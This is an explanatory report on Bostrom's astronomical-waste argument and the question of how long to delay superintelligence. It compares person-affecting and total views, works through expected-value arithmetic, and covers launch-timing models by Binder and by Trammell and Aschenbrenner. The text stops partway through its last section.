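# Astronomical Waste and the Cost of Delaying Advanced AI

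## The question and the two ways of counting

The debate over astronomical waste is about what humanity loses by taking longer to develop its most powerful technologies. While their benefits are delayed, the energy of the stars goes unused, and people die of things that a more advanced society might cure. But if humanity hurries, it may destroy itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the problem for technology in general in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Today the debate is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the practical question is whether to slow its development.

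Delaying an advanced AI system by a year gives researchers another year to find out how it might fail and to fix some of the problems. Its full deployment then becomes less likely to end in catastrophe, though nobody knows by how much. But any benefits also arrive a year late. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of people who die every day from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000. That is about 62 million a year, and if superintelligence could have saved many of them, their deaths count against the delay. Waiting also prolongs the world's exposure to other dangers, such as new bioweapons, that a well-behaved system might help contain.

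People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about whose losses belong in the sum.

### What the sum is

The sum is usually an expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose a storm has stranded 100 people on a wreck. If a lifeboat sets out now, it has a 70% chance of reaching them, so the expected number of people saved is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If the crew waits an hour, the wind will drop and the chance will rise to 90%, but 20 of the 100 people will have drowned. The expected number is then 0.9 × 80 = 72, so waiting is slightly better. If 25 people drowned during the hour instead of 20, the expected number would be 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, and the crew should leave at once.

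Expected value does not account for how people feel about gambles. Saving 70 people for certain has the same expected value as a 70% chance of saving 100. Bostrom's 2026 paper gives the example of a coin flip that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you on tails. The flip leaves your expected years of life unchanged, but few people would take it.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity might die out early, survive but stagnate permanently, reach an advanced state in a form that loses most of the possible value, or reach a good state and later ruin it. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, so descendants who had changed themselves beyond recognition could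 still count as a success. By this definition, a pause that became permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it, which is awkward for supporters of delay.

This advanced state is technological maturity, in which a civilisation has nearly all physically attainable technological capabilities. Bostrom expects such a civilisation to be able to settle space with self-replicating probes, modify human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run minds. It would get far more value from each unit of matter and energy than we do, and could reach vastly more of both. If superintelligence can do research much better than people can, its arrival would bring maturity much closer, which is why an argument about settling space became an argument about AI.

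On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. *Population Ethics*, an online guide, explains that this total can be calculated by multiplying the number of people by their average well-being. Two billion people with a well-being level of 5 therefore make a better world than one billion at a level of 8. Creating a happy person counts as a gain in the same way as making an existing person happier, and it makes no difference whether that person lives now or in a million years. Bostrom's later papers call a standpoint that gives weight to possible future people in this way "impersonal".

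Person-affecting views reject the part about creating people. On these views what matters is how our actions affect particular people, and the mere chance to add happy lives gives us no reason to do so. In this debate that mainly means people already alive, for a reason that Bostrom tucks into a footnote. Any action with a large effect on the future also changes who gets born, since a slightly different history brings different sperm to different eggs. The people of the year 2200 will mostly owe their existence to the choices we make now, so those choices can hardly have left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. That leaves the eight billion or so who exist today. (Philosophers have worked out many variants, and some of them give future people more standing.)

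The person-affecting view counts a stranger on the other side of the world as much as oneself, so it is not selfish. It also does not require discounting later years, so it is not short-sighted. If medicine could keep a living person healthy for a thousand years, the last of those years could count as much as the first.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows the difference. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a larger gap between peace and the first war, but he believed the gap between the two wars was very much greater. On the total view he is right, provided that the survivors would rebuild and their descendants would have good lives for a very long time, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all those future lives. If only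 people now alive count, most people are right, because the first war kills 99 people for every one that the second adds.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, often because so many people could live then. There is also a strong version, which makes the far future *the* key priority. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill introduced it, and the EA Forum's wiki entry on longtermism lists Bostrom's work among its precedents. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.)

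Longtermism and the total view are separate claims, though people often hold both. Someone can care about the far future without accepting the total view, for example out of loyalty to humanity's shared projects. This is roughly the position of the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes. Someone can also want to prevent extinction without caring about the far future, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. Bostrom put that loss at around 40 years of life for each of the six billion people living in 2003.

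### One delay, counted twice

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would lower the risk to 9%. Suppose also that a successful launch would quickly end nearly all deaths from ageing and disease. The odds are invented and the calculations are this report's own; only the daily death toll comes from Bostrom.

Of the eight billion people now alive, 90%, or 7.2 billion, can expect to survive if the launch is today. If it is in ten years, about 620 million people will have died first, and 91% of the remaining 7.38 billion, or about 6.7 billion, can expect to survive. The 620 million includes a few children born during the decade, but this makes little difference.

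```
launch today:          0.90 × 8.00 billion = 7.20 billion
launch in ten years:   0.91 × 7.38 billion = 6.72 billion
```

So the delay loses nearly half a billion people. The extra safety saves about 74 million lives, but several times as many people die during the wait.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten years of work reduced the risk to 2%, the second line would come to 7.23 billion and waiting would be better. If superintelligence did not extend lifespans, the 620 million would die on either schedule, and the delay would clearly increase expected years of life.

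Someone who holds the total view applies the same facts to a much larger total. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a deliberately modest estimate of the future's size: a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives of normal length. Even if a ten-year delay wiped out everything of value in those ten years, it would lose only a hundred-millionth of that future, or 100 million lives. Cutting the extinction risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it in expectation, or 100 trillion lives, which is a million times the loss. If the 620 million deaths are added to the loss, the benefit is still more than 100,000 times as large.

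The two people in this example agree on the facts. They accept the same odds and the same death toll, and both think the 620 million deaths are terrible. The one who holds the total view sees those deaths as a real loss, but a small one compared with the loss of 100 trillion lives. The other doesn't count the 100 trillion lives as a loss at all, because if they never begin, nobody has been deprived of anything. More research on AI safety would change the odds for both of them and might lead them to the same policy, but it would not settle which of these losses to count.

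A person could also combine the two ways of counting, giving some weight to lives that have not begun and more to those that have. Bostrom allows for such mixed views, and says only that they might or might not lead to one of the same conclusions, depending on what they combine.

### Two senses of "astronomical waste"

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean what the subtitle of his 2003 paper describes, "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". It is the value lost because the resources of space go unused before humanity reaches technological maturity. The loss grows each year until the delay ends.

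Many later writers also use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* (2023) collects examples. Carl Shulman writes of the expected astronomical waste "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact", and Siebe Rozendal says that extinction would be "an 'astronomical waste'". Gwern Branwen links to Bostrom's paper to support a claim about how much utility would be lost if humanity went extinct.

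The shift in meaning is understandable, because extinction is a permanent delay, which wastes everything a temporary one would and all the remaining value too. But the two losses differ enormously in size. By the wiki entry's rough estimate, a decade of delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth.

The two senses also have opposite implications. Astronomical waste in Bostrom's sense is a reason to hurry, though he thinks other reasons outweigh it, while in the later sense it is a reason to be careful. A reader who meets the phrase in an argument about pausing AI therefore needs to check which loss the writer means. The EA Forum entry suggests using "astronomical stakes" for what extinction would lose, so that "astronomical waste" can keep its first meaning. From here on, the phrase has only that first meaning, which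 is the one that suits a question about timing.

### How the debate developed

Bostrom's 2003 paper argued that utilitarians should resist the temptation to push for speed, despite the size of the waste, because even a small change in the chance of survival matters more. A short section near the end conceded that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed. Bostrom repeated the main argument in the 2013 paper, where a delay of several million years counts as "brief", and longtermist writers took it up as a reason to work on preventing extinction. The concession got much less attention, although Bostrom returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a short passage headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on that part of the book, explains that people now alive may well die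 within the century, and advanced technology might save them. The notes add that once very long lives look achievable, the same people have much more to lose in a catastrophe and should become more careful again. In 2026 Bostrom examined the person-affecting side in full in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that models how long existing people should want to wait. In his preface to the online version, he says that he had planned to cover the impersonal side as well, but had put it off to future work "which might never get done". The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew attention to the paper that February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Some of the replies were hostile. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper itself disclaims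 support for any particular policy, and a reply to a critic in the LessWrong discussion of it declines to call the person-affecting stance correct, defending it only as one possible part of a more complicated view.

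## The argument that safety outweighs speed

Bostrom began his 2003 paper by estimating how many people could live on the energy that nearby stars now radiate into empty space. He used the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. A civilisation with very advanced nanotechnology might surround a star with computers that perform 10⁴² operations per second, a figure he took from the futurist Robert Bradbury. A human brain seems to perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second at most. If a computer that does what a brain does also has the experiences a brain has, multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star and dividing by the operations per brain gives the number of people the supercluster could support.

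```
all stars together:         10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
divided by one human mind:  10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ people alive at once
```

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Many people doubt that software could be a person, so Bostrom also gives an estimate that counts only biological humans, with ten billion around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the number of people on Earth today.

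Bostrom meant both estimates to be conservative. Milan Ćirković had earlier put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century or more, by assuming that a civilisation could make productive use of all the energy now wasted, which no known technology comes close to doing. The supercluster is also only a small part of the universe that humanity could settle. Bostrom limited his estimates to it because it was big enough to make his point, and because more distant regions are more likely to have been settled by another civilisation before humans could reach them.

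On their own, these numbers are an argument for hurrying. Anyone who brought the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second, perhaps by making the economy slightly more productive, would add 10²⁹ lives to history, and hardly any charity could match that. Bostrom makes this point himself, and adds that the argument should persuade more than just utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. People who care about friendship, good character or art have the same reason to want more of them.

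Bostrom stands by his numbers but rejects the argument for haste. If the goal is as many good lives as possible, the chance that those lives ever begin also matters, since an existential catastrophe could prevent them. Any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years, so a small change in the chance of reaching them matters far more than a small change in the date. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

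### Where the 10 million years come from

Bostrom does not show his working, so the derivation here and the variations further down are this report's own. Suppose a mature civilisation would last for one billion years and produce the same value every year. A delay reduces the total value by removing some of those years, while a lower risk raises the probability of getting the whole total.

```
share of the future lost by waiting t years:       t ÷ 1,000,000,000
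share gained by cutting risk one percentage point: 1 ÷ 100
the two are equal when t = 10,000,000 years
```

The figure of "over 10 million" years is cautious for two reasons. Bostrom writes of "billions" of years, and the calculation above assumes that humanity would almost certainly survive anyway. If the chance of survival were only 50%, raising it to 51% would increase the expected value of the future by 2% and would be worth nearly 20 million years of delay.

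The same calculation gives the yearly loss of future value, which is one part in a billion. A year's delay is then worth its cost if it lowers existential risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. (Receding galaxies and unrelated dangers change this figure, and the next section deals with them.)

The number of stars and the speed of the computers do not affect the result, because they increase the waste from delay and the loss from extinction by the same factor. Someone who finds 10³⁸ people absurd, and instead imagines ten billion living on Earth, gets the same 10 million years as long as a population of that size could last for a billion years. The size of the future does matter when we compare either loss with something outside the calculation, such as the deaths of people now alive.

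One percentage point of existential risk is a plausible amount. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20%, though he warned that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement.

### Why there has to be a ceiling

The derivation assumes that a year's delay makes a mature civilisation arrive a year late and changes nothing else about it. If Gutenberg had built his printing press a century earlier, and everything since had also happened a century sooner, people in the 1920s would have had our medicine and benefited greatly. But if technology eventually gets as good as physics allows, people living a million years from now would be no better off, because technology would have reached that limit long before in either case.

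In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots how well humanity is doing at each moment and treats the area under the curve as the value of the future. If there is a limit to how well humanity can do, the curve climbs for a while and then stays flat for a very long time. A delay moves the climb slightly to the right, which removes only a thin strip from an enormous area.

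Bostrom's conclusion mostly fails without a ceiling on annual value. Suppose the value of each year kept growing by 2% for as long as humanity lasted. A civilisation that started a year late would be about 2% worse off in every later year, so the delay would lose about 2% of the future's value, rather than the billionth lost with a ceiling. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to about six months.

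Growth like that cannot continue, which supports the argument. Even at a tenth of a percent per year, a million years of growth would multiply the economy by about 10⁴³⁴. The Milky Way has about 10⁶⁸ atoms, so each atom would have to be worth far more than everything we produce today. Progress may continue for centuries or even many thousands of years, but that is very short compared with a billion years.

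The ceiling might apply only to technology, though, and a civilisation could keep spreading after its technology stopped improving. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom expects it to take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources that humanity could eventually obtain. If the resources in use grow with the volume of an expanding sphere, a delay cuts off the last years, which are by far the richest. Over a billion-year future, this makes the loss about four times as large, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 2.5 million years. The correction makes no difference to a decision about delaying by a decade.

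The effect of a delay also depends on what brings the future to an end. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* starts with the case in which humanity ends on a fixed date, whatever we do. Advancing progress by a year then replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, much higher one. A delay does the reverse. But if the end came a set time after maturity, a delay would push the end back too, and the mature period would be just as long. Astronomical waste depends on the first case, because the stars burn down regardless of when we reach maturity.

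Delay also carries some risk. The timing of an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption doesn't depend on our progress, and a more advanced civilisation would have a better chance of surviving one. But this effect is small. Humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom judges the chance that one will cause our extinction in the next century to be extremely low. He expects most of the risk to come from technologies that people have yet to invent. Faster progress brings forward both those dangers and the defences against them, so what matters most is which we get first. Prosperity might also make societies more cooperative and better at handling danger, but that claim is much more speculative than the observation that progress has improved life so far.

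### What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think typical lives are worthwhile even now, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably provide at least the minimum conditions for a decent life. He does not say what would follow if the assumption were false. In that case, each second of delay would be good because it would prevent an enormous number of lives not worth living, and it would be better never to settle space at all.

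Bostrom also assumes that value adds up, so that one person's happiness does not count for less because many other people are happy too. He concedes that part of what makes a world good might be its diversity, and that the ten-trillionth culture might add less diversity than the tenth. But he argues that the waste is still enormous as long as some significant part of what is good keeps adding up.

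The last assumption is that a good thing counts equally whenever it happens. Bostrom says that "some degree" of discounting later years would not change the conclusion, but there he means the conclusion that the waste is a huge loss. That claim holds up fairly well. If we discount by 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today, but by his figures a single star could support 10²⁵ simulated people, so plenty of value remains.

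His claim about the 10 million years is much more sensitive to the discount rate. At a rate of 1%, each year of delay loses 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only one year. At 0.1%, it justifies ten years. The original figure roughly holds only if the rate is no more than about a billionth per year, which is almost no discounting. Utilitarians can accept this because they usually refuse to discount well-being merely because it comes later. An economist who discounts future well-being at an ordinary rate cannot, and would have to compare each delay with the risk it removes.

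Bostrom mentions that even utilitarians might have to accept some discounting if our actions could affect infinitely many people, because the sums would no longer have a definite answer and discounting is one way to make them finite. He sets that possibility aside in 2003, and in 2013 he still lists infinite values and extremely small probabilities among the unsolved problems for theories of this kind.

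### From a calculation to a rule of thumb

In 2003 Bostrom told utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". His 2013 paper extends this advice to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. He calls the rule "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an OK outcome, defined as any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He considers it a rule of thumb, because there are other moral goals besides preventing catastrophes. Maxipok also differs from the rule of choosing whichever action has the best worst case. Bostrom points out that some risk of extinction will always remain, so that rule would have us act as if extinction were coming and enjoy ourselves while we can.

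Maxipok leaves out timing, so an OK outcome that takes ten thousand years to arrive counts as much as one that arrives next century. This is a reasonable simplification if a year of delay reduces the future's value by a billionth, but a bad one if it reduces it by 1%.

The 2013 paper also extends the estimates beyond the supercluster, to everything that humanity could reach. Bostrom gets at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years if most minds run on computers. But he first makes his case with a modest figure of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, which makes cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point worth 100 million lives. He then uses the estimate for computer minds, giving it only a 1% chance of being correct, and concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, which is ten billion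 times more. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the exact numbers matter little at this scale.

A calculation that gives the same advice after an error of ten orders of magnitude should make a reader uneasy, because its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether we should trust expected values when the stakes are so large and the probabilities so small. This worry applies much less to the comparison between risk and delay, because the size of the future cancels out and the changes in risk under discussion may be whole percentage points.

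### Improving the future as well as securing it

Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this was a mistake. He said Bostrom's argument shows that effects on the very long run outweigh effects on the short run, but not that preventing existential catastrophes is the best way to have good long-run effects. Beckstead therefore proposed replacing the aim of reducing existential risk with the broader aim of improving humanity's long-term development, which he calls its trajectory.

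The original aim already covered permanent and drastic losses that involve no deaths. Beckstead adds permanent but not drastic changes, such as slightly worse institutions or somewhat greater inequality.

Beckstead thinks this version might appeal to people who see no value in creating extra lives. To show why, he uses a case of Parfit's, in which a community uses up its resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. Because the choice also changes who gets born, nobody in particular is worse off for it, but most of us still think the community did something wrong. Beckstead concludes that how well future people live matters, whoever they turn out to be, and matters in proportion to how many of them there are. He calls this the Principle of Scale. Someone could accept it without thinking that extinction would be a loss to the unborn. They would then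 have a reason to wait if waiting made the future better, but little reason to mind astronomical waste, which consists mainly of lives that never begin.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, takes the adjustment further with an example in which following maxipok would be a mistake. In the example, advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but leave the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% less valuable. The essay splits the effect on expected value into two parts, shown below with the original future worth 1.

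```
from the lower risk of catastrophe:   0.01 × 1.00 = +0.01
from the worse future:                1.00 × −0.05 = −0.05
total:                                              −0.04
```

Maxipok recommends the world government because it looks only at the first line.

The essay quotes Bostrom's answer to this. The concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he suggests that many civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best one. In that case there would be few permanent 5% losses to worry about. The essay's counterexample is a hypothetical dictator who controls the world forever. That future could be anything from terrible to wonderful depending on what he wants, and nothing guarantees that he will discover what is good or care about it if he does.

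This objection to the idea that futures come in only two kinds seems right. It is harder to show that anyone today can make the future 5% better and have the improvement last. The benefits of a good constitution can disappear within a few centuries, while extinction is permanent. The essay's case for lasting improvements rests on the possibility that values, institutions and the distribution of power will be locked in this century, especially if people hand control to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can).

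This gives delay a second possible benefit. The essay suggests postponing such AI, perhaps through international agreements or limits on computing power, to give humanity longer to deliberate before it makes choices it cannot undo. By the earlier arithmetic, a thousand-year delay would be worthwhile if it made the future a millionth better, even if it left the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

### When waiting does not help

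Bostrom uses "safety" to mean the probability that humanity will eventually settle space. Going slowly can raise that probability, but it doesn't always. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, does enormous harm and allows no effective defence. Drawing more slowly doesn't remove a black ball from the urn. The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare, for example by learning to coordinate well enough to keep a dangerous technology away from people who would misuse it.

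Waiting can also raise the risk, and then the same reasoning counts against it. Anyone who would accept 10 million years of delay to remove a percentage point of risk should be just as unwilling to add one by waiting. If a new vaccine technology would protect the world from engineered pandemics, for example, Bostrom's argument supports developing it quickly.

Bostrom's 2013 paper compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could stay on the launch pad or out in space for a long time. In between, it is burning fuel, and hovering to save fuel would only delay a crash. Bostrom thinks we are in a similar position and need a course that eventually takes us somewhere safe. He admits that nobody knows what that course is, and says the shortest path may not be the best one.

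A pause might also never end, for instance if a stable world regime kept blocking new technology. Suppose a ten-year pause has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanent, and permanent stagnation would lose nearly all of the future's value. The expected loss is about a thousandth of the future's value, which is 100,000 times the loss from a ten-year delay alone. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to reduce other existential risks by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

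## What a year of delay costs the long-term future

If a year of delay only removes one year from a billion-year future, it loses a billionth of that future. But during that year, galaxies also move out of reach, stars burn fuel, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen. Each of these adds to the yearly loss of future value, called d in the formulas below. The physical losses are tiny even compared with a billionth. The dangers on Earth may be a million times larger, and they change how long someone with the total view should want to wait. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

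### Receding galaxies and burning stars

The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal leaving Earth today would never reach anything beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of volume lost is three times the share of radius lost.

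```
share of radius lost per year:  1 ÷ 16.5 billion
share of volume lost per year:  3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion
```

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) rounds the annual loss to one part in five billion, which is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. He admits that this might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste", but rejects that strategy because what matters is the share of our potential that we lose, and that share stays small for a very long time.

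| If humanity sets out after | Share of today's reachable galaxies it can still reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only 55 galaxies |

By Ord's figures, the expansion of the universe takes 50 million years to put 1% of reachable galaxies out of reach. If this were the only loss from waiting, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify about 50 million years of delay, five times as long as Bostrom's estimate. The percentage lost is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, although slower craft can reach far fewer galaxies.

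These numbers rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on this model, and that a very different one would require a new analysis. The loss also depends on what a civilisation wants. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why alien civilisations might be lying dormant, a civilisation that values contact between its parts would gain little by spreading beyond the largest cluster of galaxies that gravity holds together, because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut that cluster off from everything else.

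The loss from wasted starlight, Bostrom's original concern, is about as large as the loss from delayed expansion. The Sun has fuel for roughly another five billion years, so a year of its light is about one part in five billion of what remains. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so they lose a much smaller fraction each year. Together, the losses from expansion and starlight are less than half a billionth per year of delay.

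The missing starlight may hardly matter. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling towards a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light before it disappears. A civilisation that could capture this energy would have little need for the starlight, though nobody knows how to build the equipment. Ord also notes that the minimum energy needed for a computation falls with temperature. Because the universe is getting colder, a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible might gather its resources and then wait over a trillion years before starting to compute. He cautions that other factors, such as the hardware, might limit computation before energy does.

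### Dangers that do not wait

A town below a cracked dam runs a small risk every night it leaves the dam alone. To repair the crack, engineers would have to drain the reservoir through an old sluice, which could bring down the whole wall. The nightly danger is a state risk, which comes from being in a certain situation and builds up for as long as that situation lasts. The danger from draining the reservoir is a transition risk, which the town takes once, on the way to a safer situation. The town may be right to wait for better engineers, unless the dam is likely to burst before they arrive.

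Launching superintelligence is a transition risk in this sense. The state risks are everything else that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects in the meantime. Natural disasters are the smallest part of the state risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 per year. This is an upper limit, but even a hundredth of it would be over ten times Bostrom's figure of one in a billion.

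Human activity poses a much greater danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example sets the yearly chance of a human-made existential catastrophe at 0.1%, to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Over a century this comes to nearly 10%. Nobody has measured this risk, and estimates of total existential risk usually include AI, which must be subtracted here because the model counts it separately. Still, if the yearly risk from everything except AI is even a hundredth of 0.1%, the state risk is ten thousand times the loss from a slightly shorter future.

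A disaster counts in full only if it is permanent. If a nuclear war set civilisation back a thousand years and the survivors rebuilt, the lost time would reduce the future's value by only about a millionth on the total view. But the survivors would have to go through the dangerous period again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to get through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and might be less lucky.

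### The best moment to launch

In 2021, Damon Binder built a simple model of this trade-off in which a successful launch lets humanity achieve its full potential and a failed one kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of success, so the model leaves out anything good or bad that happens before the launch, as well as outcomes worse than extinction.

The rule that follows is to keep waiting as long as a year's delay raises the chance of a good launch by a larger proportion than the year's state risk takes away. If the chance of success will rise from 80% to 82%, that is a gain of 2.5%, which is easily worth a 0.1% risk of dying in the meantime. Once the chance is 99%, there is little left to gain. If the state risk never falls below some minimum, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever means certain death. (This assumes that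 nothing else could make the world safe.)

Calculating a launch date requires a rate of safety progress. Let p0 be the probability that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and let r be the continuous yearly rate at which waiting lowers it. After t years, the probability p is p0 e^(−rt). If d covers the physical losses as well as the state risk, the expected value of launching at time t is as follows.

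```
value of launching after t years:  V(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))
rate of change of V:               e^(−dt) × [ r p − d (1 − p) ]
V is highest when:                 r p = d (1 − p)
which gives:                       p = d ÷ (d + r)
and a wait of:                     t = ln(p0 ÷ p) ÷ r
```

In the second line, r p is the safety gain from waiting another moment, and d (1 − p) is the loss. Early on, the gain is larger. As the risk falls, there is less left to remove, so the gain shrinks until the two terms are equal.

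Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each year of waiting cuts that chance by a tenth of its current level, so r is about 0.105. The table shows when to launch for different values of d.

| Yearly loss (d) | What it might represent | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 billion | receding galaxies only | 1 in 530 million | 175 years |
| 1 in a billion | Bostrom's estimate | 1 in 105 million | 160 years |
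| 1 in 870,000 | upper limit on natural extinction | 1 in 92,000 | 93 years |
| 0.1% | human-made dangers | 0.94% | 29 years |
| 1% | a very dangerous world | 8.7% | 8 years |

A millionfold increase in d, from a billionth to a thousandth, only shortens the wait from 160 years to 29, because each extra decade of waiting removes about two thirds of the remaining risk. If d is above about 2.6% a year, the best time to launch is now.

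The longest waits in the table are hard to take literally. They require safety research to keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for a century and a half, and somebody to recognise when the odds of disaster have reached one in a hundred million, which nobody could check. These rows are better read as advice to wait until safety research has stopped reducing the risk.

The 29-year figure is less extreme, and missing that date by a decade hardly matters. If a future with no risk and no delay is worth 100, then with d at 0.1%, launching now is worth 80. Waiting ten years raises this to 92, which is most of the possible gain. Waiting 29 years gives just over 96, and waiting 40 years gives just under 96.

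The rate of safety progress matters more, and its effect is less obvious. With d still at 0.1%, if risk fell by 1% a year instead of 10%, the best delay would be about 79 years, and the launch would still carry a 9% risk. If risk fell by less than 0.4% a year, there would be no reason to wait. So someone who expects slow but steady progress should want a longer delay than someone who expects fast progress, but someone who expects almost no progress should want no delay.

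Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends the danger, but the best launch date doesn't depend on this. If a 0.1% yearly risk continued forever afterward, humanity could expect about another thousand years, and a year's delay would still lose about a thousandth of the value. Much less would be at stake, though, because a thousand-year future is far smaller than the ones in Bostrom's estimates.

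### Rivals and permanent pauses

Binder points out that the people deciding when to launch may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. People who mainly want to stay alive face a similar choice, but with their own yearly chance of dying in place of d. A government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at a risk of 8.7%, while humanity as a whole might want to wait until the risk fell to 0.94%. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could raise existential risk if it made the system safe enough for the government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else.

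This effect is weaker if safety is improving anyway. Suppose the risk is 10% and a new technique cuts it to 8% overnight, so the government launches immediately. Without the technique, it would have waited about 16 months, until ordinary progress brought the risk down to 8.7%, and then launched a slightly more dangerous system. The technique does harm only if something useful would have happened in those 16 months, such as an agreement not to launch.

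The chance that a pause becomes permanent also adds to d. If that chance is one in 10,000 for every year of the pause, d rises by 0.01 percentage points. If Bostrom's billionth is the only other loss, this shortens the wait from 160 years to 51. With a state risk of 0.1%, it shortens the wait only from 29 years to 28.

The chance that a pause becomes permanent may instead arise all at once, when governments create an authority strong enough to enforce the pause. In that case, it doesn't affect how long the pause should last, but it may affect whether to start one. In the example with d at 0.1%, a well-timed launch is worth just over 96 and an immediate one 80, so the pause is worth starting unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above about 17%.

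### Whether the end date moves too

The calculation uses the same d whatever else the delay slows down, but Ord's work on advancing progress shows that a delay shortens humanity's best period only if the end comes on a fixed date. If humanity will instead destroy itself a set time after inventing some technology, delaying all technology by a year also postpones the end by a year. Humanity then gains a year at roughly today's level and loses none of its best years.

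No policy would change how fast galaxies recede or how often asteroids strike, so both belong in d under any policy. The risk from engineered pandemics depends on what is paused. If a pause covered only AI, biotechnology would keep advancing and the yearly danger might grow, whereas slowing all of science would also delay the most dangerous pathogens. Nuclear weapons already exist, so every year of waiting carries some risk of nuclear war under either kind of pause.

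### Whether going faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. In the simplest version of their 2024 model, each level of technology has its own yearly chance of catastrophe, called the hazard rate. Humanity passes through each level once, and the total risk depends on how long it spends at each one.

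```
cumulative risk (X):   hazard rate × years spent, added up over all levels
chance of survival:    e^(−X)
```

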